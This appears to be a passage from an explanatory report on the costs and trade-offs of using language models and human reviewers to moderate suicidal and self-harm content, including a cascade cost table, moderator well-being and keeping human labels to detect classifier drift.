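Krishnan and colleagues paid about $1.05 to label 1,000 posts with Claude Haiku 4.5 at July 2026 list prices, with each prompt and post totaling about 1,000 tokens. The same posts cost $0.14 with GPT-4o mini and $7.13 with Claude Fable 5, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint was free. Adding examples to Claude Haiku's prompt raised the cost to $1.52.

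Applied to the service with 10 million messages a day, these prices make a strong case for the cascade:

| Step | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on every message | $10,500 |
| GPT-4o mini on every message | $1,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 71,300 flags | $75 |
| People on the 71,300 flags | about $46,000 |
| People on the 10,800 flags left after the second check | about $7,000 |

The human costs assume $0.65 per item, the price of reviewing one of Levi and colleagues' videos, and a short text may well cost less to review. Even at a tenth of that price, a $75 check that removes 60,000 items from the queue would save about $3,900 in human review. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model, could easily be worth using at this stage. Running it on the flags would cost about $510 a day, which an operator paying $0.65 per review would recover if it correctly rejected about 800 more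 flags than a cheaper model. However, it was less accurate than Claude Haiku on the Reddit benchmark, so an operator would have to test whether it does reject that many more.

Another reason to automate is to spare reviewers from disturbing content. Levi and colleagues cite research on the harm it does to moderators' well-being. The psychiatrists who labelled posts for Krishnan and colleagues were used to such material, set their own pace and could stop whenever they liked, but a moderator with a quota may have none of these protections.

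A cascade does little to reduce reviewers' exposure to distressing messages, because it mostly removes harmless ones. In the example, the second check cuts the messages to read from 71,300 to 10,800, but the truly suicidal ones among them fall only from 4,300 to 4,085. Each remaining reviewer then sees six times as many real cases per hour. To reduce the total exposure, a company has to let software settle some of the clear true cases too, for instance by showing a helpline without review or blocking known images. It should also shorten shifts as the queue becomes more distressing. Samaritans say that any site with human moderators must give them good training and support.

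For most messages, the alternative to a model is no review, so refusing any automatic decision until models match the best clinicians would, in practice, leave most people without help. Having people read all 10 million messages at $0.65 each would cost $6.5 million a day, and few users would want strangers to read their private conversations. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Pinterest's model nearly matched its reviewers. The two comparisons with the most detailed figures here, on videos and on hospital notes, used models several generations behind the best available in late 2026.

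This argument is persuasive for helplines, research labels and the first pass of a queue. It is weaker for removal and alerts, where the alternative is often a trained person who reads a short list of flagged items. There, a better average score isn't enough, because the model's errors may fall mostly on people who disclose their own thoughts of self-harm or write in coded language.

A company that cuts its moderators also loses the people who label its test samples. Without new labels, it has no good way of knowing when its classifier has started to fail, because slang changes, vendors update their models, and last year's error rates may no longer hold. Reading 1,000 of the second check's rejections and 1,000 unflagged messages a day would take about 67 hours at two minutes each, or eight or nine full-time shifts, which is a small team for a service of this size.
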